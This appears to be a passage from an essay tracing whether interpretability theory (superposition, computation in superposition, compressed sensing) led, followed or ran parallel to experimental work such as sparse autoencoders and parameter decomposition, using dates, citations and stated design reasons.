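Three papers then brought sparse autoencoders (SAEs) into interpretability. The first was *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), an interim report from the AI safety company Conjecture by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, and *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, appeared within weeks of each other in autumn 2023.

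| Date | Work | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Sparse coding | method |
| 2004–2006 | Compressed sensing | mathematics |
| 2018 | Sparse coding of word senses | experiment and mathematics |
| 2020 | Superposition hypothesis | explanation of observed neurons |
| September 2022 | Toy models of superposition | theory and toy experiments |
| December 2022 | First sparse-autoencoder report | toy experiment |
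| Autumn 2023 | Dictionary learning on language models | experiment |
| Early 2024 | Universal AND | mathematics |
| September 2024 | Lower bounds on computation | mathematics |
| January 2025 | Parameter decomposition | method |
| 2025–2026 | Trained toy models of computation | toy experiments |
| February 2026 | Bounds for linear read-off | mathematics |

The table shows that researchers were already training SAEs on language models before anyone published a general construction for computing in superposition, so the construction can't have inspired the method.

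### What the dictionary-learning papers cite

In "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022), Elhage and colleagues listed three strategies for dealing with superposition. One was to find the feature directions of an ordinary network after training, which they described as a fairly standard sparse coding problem. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge took up this suggestion, and wrote in a comment published with the paper that its results and "strategic picture" had inspired their work. For their method, however, they cited papers on sparse coding from 1996 to 2003.

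The researchers tested the sparse autoencoder (SAE) on artificial activations with twice as many features as dimensions. It learned directions very close to the true ones, which was a "slight surprise" to them and to other researchers they had asked. They point to an existing textbook proof that minimising absolute values can recover such features, but they hadn't used it to predict what their SAE would do.

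Conjecture's team also chose the settings by trial and error. Dictionaries of one to eight times the true size recovered almost all the features, and larger ones needed a stronger sparsity penalty. For real networks, where nobody knows the true size, they proposed three checks that don't use the bounds from compressed sensing: whether some latents never activate, how the loss responds to the penalty, and whether dictionaries of different sizes agree.

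Cunningham and colleagues follow the same pattern. They cite Elhage and colleagues for the reason to expect more features than dimensions, and Olshausen and Field for the method. They cite Conjecture's toy experiment and the same textbook as evidence that the method can recover true features.

Their SAE resembles the toy models in using the same vectors to read features and to write them back. They explain that they expect the direction that detects a feature to be nearly the same as the one that defines it. They also mention that sharing the vectors halves the memory needed but performed worse on some data from MLP layers. Theorists later showed that a good read-off vector can differ greatly from the feature direction, so this design choice owes more to intuition and convenience than to a theorem.

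Bricken and colleagues come closest to deriving a design choice from theory. They tried several classic dictionary learning algorithms, then settled on an SAE. They wanted a method that could scale to 8 billion activation vectors, and they thought a classic algorithm might be "too strong" and find features that the network itself can't access. Exact compressed sensing is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, and they argue that a network certainly isn't doing it. An SAE's encoder, by contrast, closely resembles an MLP layer.

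The hardness result is weaker support than it looks, because basis pursuit avoids the hard search when features are sparse enough. The comparison with an MLP layer is the better argument, and it is still about what different decoders can recover. This choice therefore partly passes the fourth test. The dictionary size doesn't pass it, because Bricken and colleagues tried sizes from 1 to 256 times the number of neurons and studied a dictionary 8 times that number in detail.

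Later papers on dictionary learning cite the theory of computation in superposition but make little use of it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a reissue of Anthropic's 2024 paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, calls the universal-AND post by Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni "a very interesting discussion" in its review of related work. Liu and colleagues list both Hänni and colleagues and Adler and Shavit in their references, along with the classic work on compressed sensing.

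*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) shows how separate the theoretical and experimental literatures could be. It reports that SAEs score about as well on transformers with random weights as on trained ones. Hänni and colleagues had already warned, based on their theorem about random layers, that readable features may mean little. Yet when the paper introduces SAEs and their purpose, it cites only work from 2022 and 2023 on toy models of storage or on SAEs themselves.

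### The experiments that the theorists proposed

*Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* ends with a long list of open problems. The proposed experiments that would test the theory most directly are training small networks on the universal AND and related tasks, applying existing interpretability methods to those networks, and looking for computation in superposition in small language models.

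In 2025, Newgas trained networks on the universal AND problem. He also froze a random first layer and trained only the read-off, an experiment that Vaintrob and colleagues had planned to do. The same year, Adler and colleagues trained networks on Boolean formulas to see whether they would learn the channels that Adler and Shavit had designed. Gibson's learned Bloom filters and the network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim followed in 2026.

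Vaintrob and colleagues had also argued that the choice of loss would matter. They estimated that a toy network trained on squared error would store a number of features roughly proportional to its width. Their own standard, which limits only the largest error, allows exponentially many.

Two years later, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's results with squared error and higher powers agreed with this argument. But they justify the fourth power by saying it penalises outliers more, and don't derive it from the 2024 post. Bushnaq, who suggested the fourth power, had worked on the theory with Mendel, so the theory may well have influenced the choice even though the citations don't show it.

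Braun and colleagues, and later Bushnaq and colleagues, tested parameter decomposition on the compressed computation model. Bhagat and colleagues then found that this model probably doesn't compute in superposition, so those tests provide little evidence of how well the methods handle it. As of July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim were planning to repeat the tests on their own network, whose mechanism they largely understand.

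Nobody has conclusively done the third. Vaintrob and colleagues suggest a feature for "Will Smith", computed as the AND of "Will" at the previous token and "Smith" at the current one. Gurnee and colleagues had found word-pair neurons of this kind in 2023, but their finding doesn't settle the question.

Vaintrob and colleagues also wanted to check whether features found by dictionary learning read off the results of universal circuits. That experiment would have connected the theory directly to SAEs, but none of the dictionary-learning papers above includes it.

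### Theorists who run experiments

Many of the theorists and experimenters are the same people. Chris Olah helped name superposition in 2020, then co-authored the 2022 paper on toy models and *Towards Monosemanticity*. Sharkey and Braun wrote the first SAE report and later worked on parameter decomposition with Mendel and Bushnaq, who had developed the theory of circuits in superposition. Adler and Shavit first proved limits on computation in superposition and then, with Dan Alistarh, looked for their construction in trained networks.

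Stefan Heimersheim, who co-authored all three stages of the work on the compressed computation model, had also tested for error correction with Mendel.

In their acknowledgements, Vaintrob and colleagues thank Cunningham, Sharkey, Braun, Heimersheim and Bushnaq for discussions and comments. Mendel and Hänni worked on the post at Apollo Research, where much of the work on parameter decomposition also took place.

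The SAE groups were also in touch with each other. Bricken and colleagues describe the early SAE reports as independent responses to the toy models, but Conjecture's team thanks Bricken for comments on its first report. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, a replication by other researchers, mentions that Bricken had repeated the toy experiment at Anthropic.

Publication dates give only a rough order of events. Vaintrob and colleagues spent about four months writing their notes before releasing them. When Bushnaq and Mendel published their theory in October 2024, Apollo was already trying to decompose weights. Citations are also harder to interpret when researchers cite their own theory, because they may have thought of the experiment first.

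### Applying the four tests

| Theory | Work it may have led | Came first | Cited | Stated reason | Design choice or prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding, compressed sensing | Sparse autoencoders | yes | yes | for the method | sparsity penalty |
| Toy models of storage | Sparse autoencoders | yes | yes | yes | weak |
| Computation in superposition | Sparse autoencoders | no | later, as background | no | no clear case |
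| Computation in superposition | Parameter decomposition | narrowly | yes | one of several | expected form of the components |
| Computation in superposition | Trained toy models | yes | yes | yes | often the task itself |
| Bounds for linear read-off | Sparse autoencoders | no | no | no | no |

The last column matters most. Newgas's experiments clearly pass the fourth test, because theorists invented the universal AND task. Parameter decomposition partly passes, because Braun and colleagues had reasons from the theory to expect components of a certain form, but their training objective didn't come from it.

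### The case that theory led

The history of SAEs is the best evidence for this reading. Elhage and colleagues proposed the strategy behind them in September 2022, and by December another group had tried it and credited them. By October 2023, two groups had applied it to language models. Bricken and colleagues also pursued another strategy from Elhage and colleagues' paper, training models without superposition.

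In that second attempt, theory led researchers in the wrong direction. Elhage and colleagues had thought that building such models was possible and that the main risk was poor performance. Early toy experiments by Adam Jermyn and colleagues were encouraging. Bricken and colleagues then trained language models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons still responded to unrelated features.

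They traced the problem to the loss function. The toy models used squared error, whereas language models use cross-entropy, which depends on the probability given to the correct next token. Suppose four features are equally common, each predicts a different token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron detects only the first feature, the model predicts that token perfectly and splits its probability equally among the other three the rest of the time, for an average loss of (3/4)·ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron responds to the first two features alike, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so the neuron that mixes features gives the better model.

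A more successful prediction came from the linear representation hypothesis. Researchers had trained a transformer on moves in the board game Othello and found that a small neural network could read the state of the board from the transformer's activations, but a linear probe could not. Olah argued that the model might still represent the board linearly, using different features. Neel Nanda then found that it does. The model represents whether a piece belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white. Nanda considers this a real test of the hypothesis because the evidence at the time seemed to contradict it. The result supports an assumption behind superposition theory, but not superposition itself.

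The theory of storage clearly led in that it gave researchers a reason to look for hidden features, but it had much less influence on how they looked for them.

### The case that theory followed

Each stage of the theory also has an experimental precursor. Olah and colleagues proposed superposition to explain neurons they had already observed. Arora and colleagues used sparse coding to separate superposed word senses years before the toy models. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a 2021 paper by Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to every layer of a language model's residual stream. Elhage and colleagues proposed dictionary learning as a strategy a year later.

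The bounds for linear read-off fit this reading best. SAEs had used one-pass encoders for more than three years before Garg and colleagues worked out how many dimensions such an encoder needs. The bounds help explain what the encoder can and can't do, but they came too late to influence its design.

The order is less clear for the universal AND. Marks's puzzling XOR probes appeared just before the post, and Vaintrob and colleagues say they released their rough notes because they had become relevant to other researchers' questions. But most of the work was already done by then, so the probes affected when the theory was published and gave it a first application, but were not its source.

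This reading does not hold in general, because the researchers who designed the trained toy models of 2025 and 2026 took their tasks and questions from published theory. Bhagat and colleagues, for example, open their paper with a question they attribute to the theorists of 2024.

### The case that the two ran separately

*Scaling Monosemanticity* directly supports this reading. It describes the theory of superposition as having progressed "in parallel" with the work on decoding it, and places the universal AND on the theoretical side. The two lines of work also measured error differently. SAE researchers minimised average squared error on activations from real models, while the theorists tried to limit the worst-case error on Boolean features they defined themselves. A theorem about one kind of error often has no direct consequence for the other.

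The dates and citations for SAEs and the theory of computation fit this description well. SAE researchers already had a working method when the universal AND appeared, and they could improve it by measuring reconstruction error and scoring descriptions, without knowing how a layer computes.

The description doesn't fit parameter decomposition, where the same small group developed the theory and the method within months of each other. It also doesn't fit the years before 2024, because the first SAE researchers said plainly that they started their work because of the toy models.
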